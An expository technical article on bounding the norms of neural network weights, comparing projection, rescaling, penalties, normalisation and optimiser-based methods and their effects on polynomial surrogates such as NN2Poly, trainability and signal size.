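# Norm constraints on neural network weights and the trade-off between learnability and analysable structure

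## Weight norms and what makes a network analysable

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units called neurons. Training adjusts the numbers inside those units, mainly their weights, until the function's outputs match known examples. A network may hold thousands or billions of weights, and reading a list of them reveals almost nothing about why the network produces a particular output. One response is to restrict the weights. A norm measures the size of a list of numbers, and a norm bound is a hard limit on that size which holds throughout training. A penalty is weaker, because it discourages large weights but does not forbid them. Researchers have used norm bounds to rewrite trained networks as polynomials, to prove limits on how much a network's output can change, and to show that an algorithm can learn from a limited amount of data. However, restricting the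 weights can slow training and leave the network worse at its task.

### One neuron

A feed-forward network arranges its neurons in layers, and signals run one way, from the inputs through the hidden layers to the output. Each neuron takes the numbers x₁, …, xₚ from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed curve:

$$u = b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_px_p, \qquad y = g(u).$$

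The total u is the pre-activation, which Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues (2021), in *NN2Poly*, call the synaptic potential. The curve g is the activation function. It has to bend somewhere, because a stack of purely linear layers collapses into a single weighted sum of the inputs, however many layers there are. Four activation functions recur in work on norm bounds:

| Activation | g(u) | Output range | Steepest slope |
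|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | (eᵘ − e⁻ᵘ)/(eᵘ + e⁻ᵘ) | between −1 and 1 | 1 |
| sigmoid | 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) | between 0 and 1 | 1/4 |
| softplus | log(1 + eᵘ) | above 0 | 1 |
| ReLU | max(0, u) | 0 and above | 1 |

The slopes come from Luo's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, which also corrects the value of 1 that earlier work reported for the sigmoid.

### Measuring the weights

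Take a neuron with bias 0.2 and weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0. Its four numbers form the vector (0.2, 0.5, −0.3, 0), and the size of that vector depends on the norm:

| Norm | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of nonzero entries | 3 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute values | 1.0 |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squares | 0.616 |
| ℓ∞ | largest absolute value | 0.5 |

The ℓ0 count is not strictly a norm, since doubling every weight leaves it unchanged. Bounding it limits how many connections a neuron has, but not their strength. Weight sparsity, meaning that most weights are exactly zero, is therefore measured by ℓ0. An ℓ1 bound does not guarantee sparsity, since a neuron with a thousand weights of 0.001 each has an ℓ1 norm of 1 and no zeros. *$\ell_1$-regularized Neural Networks are Improperly Learnable in Polynomial Time* (Zhang, Lee and Jordan, 2015) is thus only loosely correct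 in describing an ℓ1 bound as imposing sparsity.

What the ℓ1 norm does control is the pre-activation. Suppose that every input lies between −1 and 1, which is a common way to scale data. Then

$$|u| \le |b| + |w_1||x_1| + \dots + |w_p||x_p| \le |b| + |w_1| + \dots + |w_p|,$$

so the pre-activation can never exceed the ℓ1 norm. The example neuron reaches its limit of 1.0 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. The ℓ2 norm gives a looser limit that grows with the number of entries: one multiplies the norm by the square root of that number, which here gives 0.616 × 2 = 1.23. With 10,000 entries, an ℓ2 norm of 1 still permits a pre-activation of 100.

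A layer's weights form a matrix with one row per neuron, and matrix norms measure the layer's gain, the factor by which it can enlarge a signal. The spectral norm, the matrix's largest singular value, is the largest possible gain when ℓ2 measures both the input and the output. When ℓ∞ measures both, the largest gain is the largest ℓ1 norm of any row. The two norms can differ greatly. If a hundred neurons each copy the same input with weight 1, the layer's largest ℓ1 row norm is 1 and its spectral norm is 10.

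The Lipschitz constant extends this idea to functions that are not linear. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change, measured in stated norms. Luo shows that the constant of a feed-forward network is at most the product of the constants of its layers and activation functions. Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis (2025), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks*, work with such a product, using the largest row ℓ1 norm for each layer, and identify it with the network's Lipschitz constant. In general, the product is only an upper bound. For example, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its layers have norms 1 and 2, so the product is 2.

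### Where the bound applies

Two papers can both claim to bound the weights and yet constrain quite different networks, because a bound may apply to each neuron, to each layer or to the network as a whole. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, cover most of the cases with one formula. They take the ℓp norm of the weights into each neuron v, and then the ℓq norm of the resulting list of neuron sizes:

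$$\mu_{p,q}(w) = \Big(\sum_{v}\Big(\sum_{i \to v}|w(i \to v)|^p\Big)^{q/p}\Big)^{1/q}.$$

Setting q = ∞ selects the neuron with the largest weight norm, so a limit on μ limits every neuron's norm separately. Setting q = p pools all the weights in the network into a single norm, and p = q = 2 corresponds to weight decay, the standard penalty on squared weights. Another version computes a norm for each layer and multiplies these norms together.

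Morala and colleagues fix the ℓ1 norm of every hidden neuron's weights, including the bias, at 1 and leave the output layer unconstrained in regression problems. Zhang and colleagues allow any norm up to a limit L, using the ℓ2 norm for the first hidden layer and the ℓ1 norm for all later layers, including the output. Maiale and colleagues limit the product of the layers' norms to a constant K. They count any hidden-layer norm below 1 as 1, so a small norm in one layer cannot offset a large norm in another.

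A per-neuron norm bound does not limit which functions a ReLU network can represent if the output layer is unconstrained, although it may change how training proceeds. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's weights and bias by a positive number c also multiplies its output by c. One can therefore rescale every hidden neuron to an ℓ1 norm of 1, working forward through the layers, and restore the original scale in the output weights without changing the function the network computes. Tanh does not have this scaling property. A tanh neuron whose pre-activation stays between −1 and 1 only produces outputs between about −0.762 and 0.762, and it never reaches the flat parts of the curve where it would act like a switch.

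### Taylor expansions and their limits

Staying off the flat parts is useful for anyone who wants a formula. A Taylor expansion replaces a function near a chosen point with a sum of powers, whose coefficients come from the function's derivatives at that point. Around 0, the expansion of tanh is

$$\tanh(u) = u - \frac{u^3}{3} + \frac{2u^5}{15} - \frac{17u^7}{315} + \dots$$

The coefficients match those for the tangent function in NIST's *Maclaurin Series and Laurent Series*, except that their signs alternate. Truncating the series gives a polynomial. Because a polynomial of polynomials is also a polynomial, NN2Poly, the conversion method of Morala and colleagues, can work through a network layer by layer and end with one polynomial in the original inputs.

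The series is valid only within a certain distance of 0, its radius of convergence. Inside that distance, adding terms brings the polynomial as close to the function as one likes. Outside it, the series fails to settle on any value. For tanh the radius is π/2, or about 1.571, the limit in MaRDI's *DLMF:4.33.E3*, an entry in an online catalogue of formulas. Nothing visible happens to the curve at 1.571. The obstacle lies among the complex numbers, where the denominator eᵘ + e⁻ᵘ equals zero at u = ±iπ/2, and a power series cannot converge beyond the nearest point of that kind. The effect on actual values is severe:

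| u | tanh(u) | up to u³ | up to u⁵ | up to u⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.458 | 0.463 | 0.462 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.746 |
| 2 | 0.964 | −0.667 | 3.600 | −3.308 |

The cubic Taylor approximation of tanh is off by roughly 0.1 at u = 1, and adding terms reduces the error. At u = 2 the cubic has the wrong sign, and each added term makes the error larger. An ℓ1 norm of 1, together with inputs between −1 and 1, keeps a neuron's pre-activation in the range where even the cubic is tolerable. The sigmoid equals ½ + ½ tanh(u/2), so its series has a radius of convergence of π, twice that of tanh. The sigmoid is the derivative of softplus, so softplus has the same radius. ReLU has a corner at 0, so it has no Taylor expansion there.

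### Four meanings of "analysable"

Researchers who call a constrained network easier to analyse may mean that it has any of four properties. One is that a faithful surrogate exists. A surrogate is a simpler function, such as a polynomial, that stands in for the network, and its fidelity is how closely it reproduces the network's outputs. Fidelity is separate from fit, which is how well the network predicts the data. Morala and colleagues report that when a network's weights are set at random under their ℓ1 constraint, the resulting polynomial matches the network's predictions perfectly. That network has learned nothing, so a surrogate can be faithful even when the network is useless for prediction. A faithful polynomial can also have too many terms for a person to understand. A cubic polynomial with every interaction has 286 coefficients for 10 inputs and 1,771 for 20.

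A network can also be analysable in the sense that a person can read its mechanism. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, train language models in which most weights are zero and look for the smallest set of connections that suffices for a given task. Their main measure of interpretability is the number of connections in that set, which they acknowledge is only a proxy for whether someone can understand what the connections do.

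"Analysable" can also mean that guarantees about the network's behaviour can be proved. If no output score can move by more than K times the change in the input, then an input change of size ε cannot alter a classifier's decision as long as the winning score leads by more than 2Kε. This holds for every input, tested or not, but it does not show which features the classifier relies on.

Finally, there may be an efficient algorithm that learns an equivalent predictor. Zhang and colleagues call this improper learning, because the predictor need not be a neural network. They require only that its expected loss be at most ε worse than that of the best network within the norm bound. Such a result applies to a whole class of networks and does not explain the weights of any particular trained one, so it is the furthest of the four from the everyday sense of understanding a network.

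### Two meanings of "learnable"

In practice, a network is learnable if gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights in directions that lower the error, reaches a good fit in a reasonable time. In theory, a class of networks is learnable if some algorithm provably reaches near-optimal performance with limited data and computation. Neither property implies the other. Zhang and colleagues note that training a network with even one hidden layer is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, yet people routinely train much deeper networks.

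The ℓ1 norm has its clearest advantage in the theoretical sense of "analysable". Neyshabur and colleagues study capacity, which is roughly how well a class of networks can match random labels. The lower the capacity, the fewer examples are needed for good results on the training data to carry over to new data. For networks deeper than two layers, they found that bounding the norm of each neuron's weights limits capacity regardless of width only if the norm is ℓ1. For example, a neuron that averages H identical copies of a signal puts a weight of 1/H on each. The ℓ1 norm of these weights is 1 for any H, but their ℓ2 norm is 1/√H. An ℓ2 limit of 1 would therefore allow the weights to be multiplied by √H, so a wide enough layer could amplify the signal by any factor. Depth is harder to control, because even with a bound on the sum of all the weights' absolute values, the number of examples needed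 grows exponentially with the number of layers.

Guarantees of this sort can also be very weak in absolute terms. The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues runs in polynomial time for a fixed depth and norm limit L, but that time grows steeply with L. For a sigmoid-like activation, one hidden layer and L = 3, their upper bound on the governing constant is about 10²⁷, and the number of examples in the guarantee grows with the square of that constant. They also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no algorithm for sigmoid-like or ReLU-like networks can run in time polynomial in L. The method may not need that much data in practice, and on images of handwritten digits they found it comparable with ordinary neural-network training.

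A weight constraint can make a network easier to analyse but harder to train. Morala and colleagues say that their constraints trade explainability against the speed and effectiveness of training.

### The question

A constraint that makes a network easier to analyse may do so only by making it less able to do its task. For example, a network whose weights are all zero satisfies any upper limit on a norm. It has an exact formula, a trivial mechanism and a Lipschitz constant of 0, but it gives the same output for every input. Maiale and colleagues cite a less extreme case, a 2018 result by Huster, Chiang and Chadha that ReLU networks under certain weight constraints cannot approximate the absolute value function, even though two unconstrained neurons compute it exactly.

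Showing that a constrained network is simpler than an unconstrained one is therefore not enough. The comparison is more informative when both networks fit the data similarly well, as when Gao and colleagues measure circuits in a sparse and a dense model with similar loss on the original training data. If the fit differs, one needs to know how much the constraint reduced accuracy, and whether a smaller or simpler unconstrained model with the same accuracy would have been just as easy to analyse.

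## Ways to impose an ℓ1 bound during training

How much accuracy a network loses under a norm bound depends partly on how the bound is imposed. An ordinary gradient step does not enforce the bound, so a neuron whose weights have an ℓ1 norm of 1 before the step may have a norm of 1.6 after it. One can move the weights back within the bound, discourage their growth with a penalty, write them in a form that fixes their norm, or change the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. These methods can produce quite different networks, even with the same norm and the same bound.

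### Projection

The textbook method is to take a gradient step and then replace the result with the nearest vector that satisfies the bound. Duchi, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2008), in *Efficient Projections onto the ℓ1-Ball for Learning in High Dimensions*, write the update as

$$w \leftarrow \Pi\big(w - \eta \nabla L(w)\big),$$

where L is the loss, η is the learning rate and Π finds the nearest point in the ℓ1 ball, the set of all vectors whose ℓ1 norm is at most z. "Nearest" refers to ordinary Euclidean distance. If the step ends inside the ball, Π changes nothing. Otherwise the algorithm works as follows:

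1. Ignore the signs and sort the absolute values from largest to smallest, giving μ₁, μ₂, …, μₙ.
2. Find the largest j for which μⱼ − (μ₁ + … + μⱼ − z)/j is above zero, and call it ρ.
3. Compute the threshold θ = (μ₁ + … + μ_ρ − z)/ρ.
4. Subtract θ from every absolute value, replace any negative result with zero, and restore the signs.

For example, the vector (0.8, 0.6, −0.2) has an ℓ1 norm of 1.6, which exceeds a bound of 1. The quantity in step 2 is 1.0 for j = 1, 0.4 for j = 2 and 0 for j = 3, so ρ = 2. The threshold is (1.4 − 1)/2 = 0.2, and the projected vector is (0.6, 0.4, 0).

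Every entry that stays nonzero shrinks by the same amount. Shrinking any entry by 0.01 lowers the ℓ1 norm by 0.01, whatever the entry's size, but the squared distance rises faster the further that entry has already moved. Spreading the reduction equally therefore meets the bound with the least squared distance, and entries no larger than the threshold become zero.

Sorting n entries takes time proportional to n log n. Duchi and colleagues also give a version that finds the threshold without a full sort, in expected time proportional to n. For text classification, where a problem may have two million features but each document contains only about a thousand, they built a third version whose running time depends mainly on the number of features in the document. That version helps little with an ordinary dense layer, because each gradient step changes nearly every weight. Projection still adds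 little computation for such a layer. Sorting the weights of a neuron with 500 inputs takes roughly nine comparisons per weight, while running a batch of 100 examples through the neuron takes 100 multiplications per weight.

The weights satisfy the bound after every projection, apart from rounding error. Duchi and colleagues assume a convex loss, for which any local minimum is also a global one. Neural network losses are generally not convex, so projection guarantees that the trained network satisfies the bound, but not that it has the lowest loss of any network that does.

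### Rescaling

A simpler method divides the vector by its norm whenever the norm exceeds the limit. The example vector becomes (0.5, 0.375, −0.125). Rescaling takes a single pass through the weights and enforces the bound as strictly as projection does. However, it moves the vector further, by a distance of 0.382 instead of 0.346, and produces no zeros.

With two weights, the ℓ1 ball of radius 1 is a diamond whose corners lie on the axes, where one weight is zero. Projection moves a region of outside points to each corner. For example, it moves (1.5, 0.3) to (1, 0), along with every other point whose first entry exceeds the absolute value of its second by at least 1. Rescaling moves each point straight towards the origin and keeps the ratio between the weights the same, so (1.5, 0.3) becomes (0.833, 0.167). A weight is zero after rescaling only if it was zero before. For an ℓ2 bound the two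 methods are identical, because the nearest point on a round ball lies on the line to the origin. The usual claim that an ℓ1 constraint favours zeros therefore assumes a method that finds the nearest point or solves the constrained problem in some other way.

Projection and rescaling can also settle on different solutions. Under plain gradient descent with rescaling, a weight vector at the limit stops changing when the gradient step points directly outwards along that vector, because rescaling then cancels the step. This is the condition for an optimum under an ℓ2 limit, but generally not under an ℓ1 limit. Suppose the ℓ1 limit is 1 and the loss is half the squared distance from (0.8, 0.6, −0.2). Projection settles at (0.6, 0.4, 0), with a loss of 0.060, and rescaling at (0.5, 0.375, −0.125), with a loss of 0.073. When a network fits worse under a norm bound, part of the difference may therefore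 be due to the method rather than the bound.

This matters for NN2Poly because its software uses rescaling. The nn2poly R package includes code for imposing the weight constraints that Morala (2026), in *Supported DL frameworks*, describes as necessary to avoid problems in the Taylor expansion. For networks built with the torch library, the code in *R/constraints_torch.R* (2024) joins each neuron's bias to its weights, computes the norm of the combined vector, caps that norm at 1 and multiplies the vector by the ratio of the capped norm to the original. A constant of 10⁻⁷ in the divisor prevents division by zero and leaves the final norm very slightly below 1.

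According to nn2poly's *R/callback.R* (2024), the rescaling runs after every training batch on every module of the network except the last. A linear output layer is therefore exempt unless a separate activation module follows it, in which case the code skips the activation instead. In the manual for the current version, *Neural Network Weights Transformation into Polynomial Coefficients*, Morala and Ucar (2026) describe the same schedule and a choice between ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms.

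The original NN2Poly paper sets each hidden neuron's norm equal to 1, but in their later description of the package, Morala and colleagues require only that the norm, bias included, stay below a given value. The code implements this upper limit, so a neuron with a norm of 0.3 keeps it, apart from the tiny effect of the added constant. In *test constraints* (2024), a file of automatic checks, the developers train a small network for three epochs (passes through the data) and confirm that the ℓ1 norms in every layer except the output are below 1. An upper limit is enough for the Taylor expansion, since smaller norms only keep the pre-activations closer to zero. Requiring equality would rule out small norms without forcing a neuron to respond to its inputs, because a neuron with a bias of 1 and all other weights at zero also has a norm of 1.

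The ℓ1 bound should cover the bias as well as the weights. Keras, a widely used neural network library, has constraint functions, but they act on one variable at a time, with separate settings for a layer's weights and its biases, according to Keras' *Layer weight constraints*. An ℓ1 cap of 1 on each would allow a combined norm of 2. With inputs between −1 and 1, the pre-activation could then reach 2, where the series for tanh no longer converges.

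### Penalties and spred

Instead of enforcing a bound, one can penalise the ℓ1 norm by minimising L(w) + λ‖w‖₁. Duchi and colleagues describe the penalty and the bound as mathematically equivalent for convex losses. In the example above, a penalty with λ = 0.2 gives (0.6, 0.4, 0), the same solution as a bound of 1, and λ equals the projection threshold. However, one has to know in advance the λ that matches a given bound. If the loss were half the squared distance from (1.6, 1.2, −0.4), the same λ would give (1.4, 1.0, −0.2), with a norm of 2.6. A penalty on a whole network also allows some neurons to have much larger norms than others. To keep every neuron's norm below 1, one would have to check the norms after training and perhaps retrain with a stronger penalty.

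Gradient descent also handles this penalty badly. The slope of λ|w| is λ for positive w and −λ for negative w, so its size does not shrink as w approaches zero. For a single weight with loss ½(w − 0.05)², λ = 0.3 and a learning rate of 0.1, the exact solution is w = 0. Starting from 0.01, gradient descent moves the weight to −0.016, then to 0.021, then to −0.006, and keeps jumping across zero. Lowering the learning rate makes the jumps smaller, but the weight will hardly ever land exactly on zero.

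Ziyin and Wang (2023), in *spred*, remove the kink by writing each penalised weight as a product, v = u × w, and applying an ordinary squared penalty to both factors:

$$L(u \odot w) + \kappa\big(\|u\|_2^2 + \|w\|_2^2\big),$$

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. For any numbers u and w, u² + w² is at least 2|uw|, with equality when u and w have the same size. Once training has balanced the two factors, the squared penalty therefore equals 2κ|v|, an ℓ1 penalty on the original weight. In the single-weight example, with κ = 0.15 and both factors starting at 0.1, v begins at 0.01 and shrinks by about 5% per step without crossing zero. It never becomes exactly zero in a finite number of steps of exact arithmetic, so in practice one stops and deletes very small weights. Ziyin and Wang suggest a cut-off of about 10⁻³ for neural networks.

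The local minima of the new problem provably correspond to those of the original penalised problem, even when the loss is not convex. The substitution therefore adds no bad local minima, although training can still end in one that was already there. The method at most doubles the memory and computation needed for training. In a test with ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, each iteration took less than 5% longer. After training, one can multiply the factors together, so the finished network needs no extra memory or computation to run.

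Ziyin and Wang tested spred on six gene-expression datasets, with 22,283 to 54,675 features each but at most 606 samples. On a breast cancer dataset with 91 samples, a network with a plain ℓ1 penalty classified 12.6% of cases correctly, while a linear model trained with spred reached 60.3%. Adding a neural network to that linear model lowered accuracy to 57.6% on this dataset but raised it by 0.6 to 9.8 percentage points on the other five. Much of the benefit on these datasets seems to come from selecting a few genes, which even a linear model can do. Spred also worked on ResNet18, a large network with roughly 11 million weights, which stayed above 90% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image dataset with only one in 500 weights remaining. Spred is a good way to solve an ℓ1-penalised problem, but like any penalty it sets no limit on a neuron's norm.

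### ℓ1 weight normalisation

Weight normalisation fixes the norm through the way one writes the weights. Biswas (2024), in *Hidden Synergy*, uses

$$w = g\,\frac{v}{\|v\|_1},$$

so that the ℓ1 norm of w is always |g|, whatever the values in v. The optimiser adjusts v and g freely, and nothing needs correcting after a gradient step. Setting g = 1 would give each neuron a norm of exactly 1. Biswas rejects this for deep networks, where he expects it to slow training, and instead lets the network learn its norms. His design, PSiLON Net, uses one value of g for all the neurons in a hidden layer and penalises the product of these values across layers, combined with the norms at the output. This product is the network's path norm, which limits its Lipschitz constant. The norm is therefore exactly equal to a known number at every step, but that number is not fixed in advance.

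Normalisation also tends to hold weights near zero. Increasing the size of one entry of v raises ‖v‖₁ and so shrinks all the other weights. This effect reverses when the entry crosses zero, so the gradient may push the entry back towards zero from either side. This usually leaves many small weights and few exact zeros. Biswas measures this with a "near-sparsity" score, which estimates the share of weights that are effectively unused. The score is 0.35 for the projected vector (0.6, 0.4, 0) and 0.12 for the rescaled vector (0.5, 0.375, −0.125).

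Biswas compared PSiLON Net with a more conventional network on 30 datasets of tabular data, with 2,000 training examples from each. Both networks had three hidden layers of 500 neurons, but the conventional one used ℓ2 normalisation and an ℓ2 penalty. PSiLON Net had the lower test error on 21 datasets. The networks differed in both normalisation and penalty, so the comparison does not show which was responsible. On Higgs, a dataset that Biswas selected because PSiLON Net did much better there, PSiLON Net's near-sparsity was 0.725, against 0.169 for the conventional network. Without any penalty, PSiLON Net's near-sparsity was still 0.496, so normalisation probably accounts for part of the difference.

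To obtain exact zeros, Biswas gradually replaced normalisation with projection over the last 1,000 of 5,000 training steps on Higgs. This set 81.7% of the weights to zero, and the test loss fell from 0.616 to 0.614. Projecting from the beginning gave a less sparse and less accurate network. In this version the projection is part of the formula for the weights, so a weight at zero may receive no gradient and get stuck there.

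A second experiment allows a more direct comparison of normalisation and projection. Biswas trained networks with ten hidden layers on 10,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. The first four networks in the table use the same kind of path-norm penalty, and the last uses an ordinary ℓ2 penalty:

| Constraint on the weights | Training loss | Test accuracy | Near-sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
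| ℓ1 normalisation, one g per layer | 0.098 | 85.9% | 0.892 |
| ℓ1 normalisation, one g per neuron | 0.112 | 85.9% | 0.802 |
| ℓ2 normalisation, one g per neuron | 0.083 | 86.4% | 0.861 |
| Projection onto the ℓ1 ball, one g per layer | 0.298 | 85.1% | 0.811 |
| ℓ2 normalisation, ℓ2 penalty | 0.315 | 83.5% | 0.693 |

The projected network had three times the training loss of the normalised one, which Biswas attributes to optimisation difficulty, but its test accuracy was only 0.8 percentage points lower. The results also weaken the case for using ℓ1 normalisation to produce sparsity, because with one g per neuron and the same penalty, the ℓ2 version was more accurate and closer to sparse. Biswas suggests that the ℓ1 networks converged a little more slowly and had not finished training within the fixed 20,000 steps.

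### Optimisers that keep weights bounded

Some optimisers limit the size of the weights without any separate constraint. Muon, an optimiser for weight matrices, replaces the gradient matrix G with msign(G), a matrix that has the same singular directions but whose nonzero singular values all equal 1. People often combine it with decoupled weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step. Leaving out momentum, the update is

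$$W \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,W - \eta\,\mathrm{msign}(G) = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,W + \eta\lambda\left(-\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{msign}(G)\right).$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the current matrix and a matrix with spectral norm 1/λ. Provided ηλ is at most 1, if the spectral norm of W starts at or below 1/λ, it stays there. If it starts above 1/λ, each step multiplies the excess by at most 1 − ηλ. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) credits Sfyraki and Wang with showing that this is a form of the Frank–Wolfe method, a standard technique for constrained problems that repeatedly moves part of the way towards an extreme point of the allowed set.

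According to *Muon as a Residual Connection*, weight decay keeps the weights inside the allowed region, and the modified gradient determines which extreme point they approach. Chen, Li and Liu (2026), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, derive the same constraint by treating Muon as part of a wider family of optimisers. In the 2025 preprint of that paper, they prove that training converges to a point satisfying the standard necessary conditions for a constrained optimum. They caution that the analysis does not yet cover general learning rates or losses with kinks.

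A spectral bound is a weak substitute for an ℓ1 bound on each neuron. With λ = 0.1, the spectral norm can reach 10, so a neuron with 10,000 inputs could have an ℓ1 norm of up to 1,000. Lion, an optimiser that uses only the sign of each entry in its update, gives an even looser bound. *LionMuon* (2026) explains that weight decay with Lion limits each individual weight to 1/λ, so the same neuron's ℓ1 norm could reach 100,000. The averaging argument also extends to the ℓ1 norm, but the matching optimiser would shrink all of a neuron's weights and then adjust only the one with the largest gradient. With λ = 1 and a suitable starting point, the neuron's ℓ1 norm would never exceed 1, though changing one weight at a time could make training slow.

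Manifold methods fix the geometry of the weights more strictly. A manifold is a curved surface that looks flat from close up, such as a sphere. Thinking Machines' *Modular Manifolds* describes optimisers that step along the tangent space, which is the flat approximation to the surface, and then make a small correction to return to the surface. For a weight vector with an ℓ2 norm of 1, the optimiser removes the part of the gradient that points along the vector, takes a step of length η, the learning rate, and divides the result by √(1 + η²). At η = 0.1 the divisor is 1.005, so the weights move a distance almost equal to the learning rate. This does not hold for an ordinary step followed by projection, because the projection may undo much of the step.

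For weight matrices, Thinking Machines propose a version of Muon that keeps every singular value at 1, so that a layer with at least as many outputs as inputs neither stretches nor shrinks its input before the bias and activation. In a small test on CIFAR-10 (three epochs, three random seeds), it achieved higher training and test accuracy than AdamW, a standard optimiser, but took longer per step. The approach does not transfer directly to an ℓ1 norm, because the surface of the ℓ1 ball has no single tangent space at its edges and corners, which are exactly the points where some weights are zero.

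## How the bound changes the size of signals inside the network

If a neuron's inputs lie between −1 and 1, capping the ℓ1 norm of its weights at 1 keeps its pre-activation in a range where a Taylor polynomial is reasonably accurate. Most neurons in a deep network take their inputs from other neurons, so this guarantee has to carry over from each layer to the next, and with tanh it does at any depth. But the cap usually makes signals much smaller than they need to be for the Taylor polynomial to be accurate.

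### The worst case

For inputs of any size, the limit on a pre-activation is the ℓ1 norm multiplied by the largest input, where the bias counts as a weight on a constant input of 1:

$$|u| \le \|w\|_1 \cdot \max(1, |x_1|, \dots, |x_p|).$$

Morala and colleagues extend this to deep networks by requiring the activation function to map the interval [−1, 1] into itself. If the data lie in that interval and every hidden neuron's weights have a norm of at most 1, the first layer's pre-activations also lie in [−1, 1]. The activation function keeps the layer's outputs in the same interval, so the argument repeats for every later layer, regardless of the number of layers or neurons.

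| Activation | Outputs for u between −1 and 1 | Meets the condition |
|---|---|---|
| tanh | −0.762 to 0.762 | yes |
| sigmoid | 0.269 to 0.731 | yes |
| ReLU | 0 to 1 | yes |
| softplus | 0.313 to 1.313 | no |

Softplus breaks the condition, but the limit on pre-activations grows slowly. Its largest output in the first layer is log(1 + e), or about 1.313, which becomes the limit on pre-activations in the second layer. Repeating the step gives a limit of log(l − 1 + e) in layer l. This limit is about 2.17 in the seventh hidden layer and doesn't pass π, the radius of convergence for softplus, until the twenty-second. A low-order polynomial may become inaccurate well before that.

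Tanh also partly protects against badly scaled data. If a new input has a value of 1.5, a first-layer pre-activation may reach 1.5, but tanh outputs always lie between −1 and 1, so the guarantee holds from the second layer onwards.

A sigmoid network can easily satisfy the limit on pre-activation size while the pre-activations in its deeper layers barely change from one input to another. Sigmoid outputs centre on 0.5, and with a norm of 1, a pre-activation in the second hidden layer can move at most 0.231 either side of a fixed midpoint. Because the sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, each further layer divides this range by at least four, so in the seventh hidden layer the limit is about 0.0002.

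### Typical signals

The worst case requires all the inputs to push in the same direction. Suppose instead that the inputs are independent, with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation σ. Their variances then add, and the standard deviation of the pre-activation is

$$\sigma_u = \sigma\sqrt{w_1^2 + \dots + w_n^2} = \sigma\|w\|_2.$$

The neuron's gain for typical signals is therefore the ℓ2 norm of its weights, without the bias. If n weights have an ℓ1 norm of 1, their ℓ2 norm can be anything from 1/√n, when they are all the same size, to 1, when only one is nonzero. The table shows the gain of a neuron with 100 inputs, and the combined gain of three such layers if the inputs to each layer are independent:

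| Nonzero weights | Gain of one layer | Gain of three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of size 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 25 of size 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| 4 of size 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 1 of size 1 | 1 | 1 |

These figures don't include the activation function, which reduces the signal further. Tanh barely reduces small signals, but the sigmoid divides them by about four.

Signals also shrink less when the inputs are correlated. If every pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.25 and all 100 weights are 0.01, the gain is 0.51 instead of 0.1. Hidden neurons are often correlated, especially in a network with only a few inputs, because they all respond to the same few numbers. However, this helps only if the weights have matching signs. With random signs, the contributions tend to cancel, and the average gain is about 0.1 however strongly the inputs are correlated. A bounded network therefore tends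 to start training with very weak signals, and training can strengthen them by concentrating the weights or aligning their signs.

### Comparison with ordinary starting weights

Standard rules for choosing the initial random weights aim to keep signals roughly the same size from layer to layer. For a layer with 100 inputs and 100 neurons, Glorot initialisation gives the weights a standard deviation of 0.1. If the weights are normally distributed, their average absolute value is 0.080, so the expected ℓ1 norm of a neuron's weights is about 8. Their ℓ2 norm is about 1, which is why signals keep their size. He initialisation, a common choice for ReLU networks, uses a standard deviation of 0.141, which gives an ℓ1 norm of about 11.

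An ℓ1 cap of 1 therefore shrinks signals severely. Rescaling the Glorot weights to meet the cap divides them by 8 and lowers the gain from 1 to about 0.125. The reduction is larger in wider layers, because the initial ℓ1 norm grows with the square root of the width. With 1,000 inputs, the norm is about 25, and rescaling lowers the gain to 0.04.

Projection would weaken the signal less. It would leave about 21 of the same 100 Glorot weights nonzero and give a gain of about 0.29, more than twice the gain after rescaling.

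The cap may not affect the first hidden layer. In a network with three inputs and 100 neurons in each hidden layer, Glorot weights give a first-layer neuron an expected ℓ1 norm of 0.33, so the cap has no effect there at the start of training. If the cap cuts the gain of the second and third hidden layers to 0.125 each, typical signals in the third layer are about 64 times smaller than they would be without the cap.

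A network trained without a norm constraint can end up with norms above 1. Morala's *Introduction to nn2poly* lists the weights of a small tanh network trained without constraints, with three inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons. In the first hidden layer, eight of the ten ℓ1 norms exceed 1, and the largest is 2.03. In the second, they range from 2.06 to 4.84, so every neuron there could in principle leave the region where the series for tanh converges. The first neuron in that layer has an ℓ1 norm of 4.02 and a gain of 1.31. Rescaling its weights to an ℓ1 norm of 1 would reduce the gain to 0.33.

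### Measured pre-activations

In the NN2Poly paper, Morala and colleagues compared a bounded and an unbounded network. They generated 500 examples from the polynomial 4x₁ − 3x₂x₃ with a little added noise, scaled the data to [−1, 1] and kept a quarter for testing. Both networks had three hidden layers of 100 tanh neurons and the same training settings. They then plotted the distribution of pre-activations in each layer on the test data. The distributions centred on zero in both networks, but they narrowed quickly with depth in the bounded network, while in the unbounded one they were wider and spread further in the deeper layers.

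The gain calculation predicts this pattern, but the evidence comes from one network of each kind, and the paper gives plots without numerical widths. The plots also do not show which neurons make a distribution wide. The nn2poly function for such plots, *plot_taylor_and_activation_potentials*, pools all the neurons in a layer, so a wide distribution could come from a few neurons or from all of them. It also draws the density on a logarithmic scale, which makes rare large values easier to see. These values matter because a single neuron that produces them can make the polynomial inaccurate.

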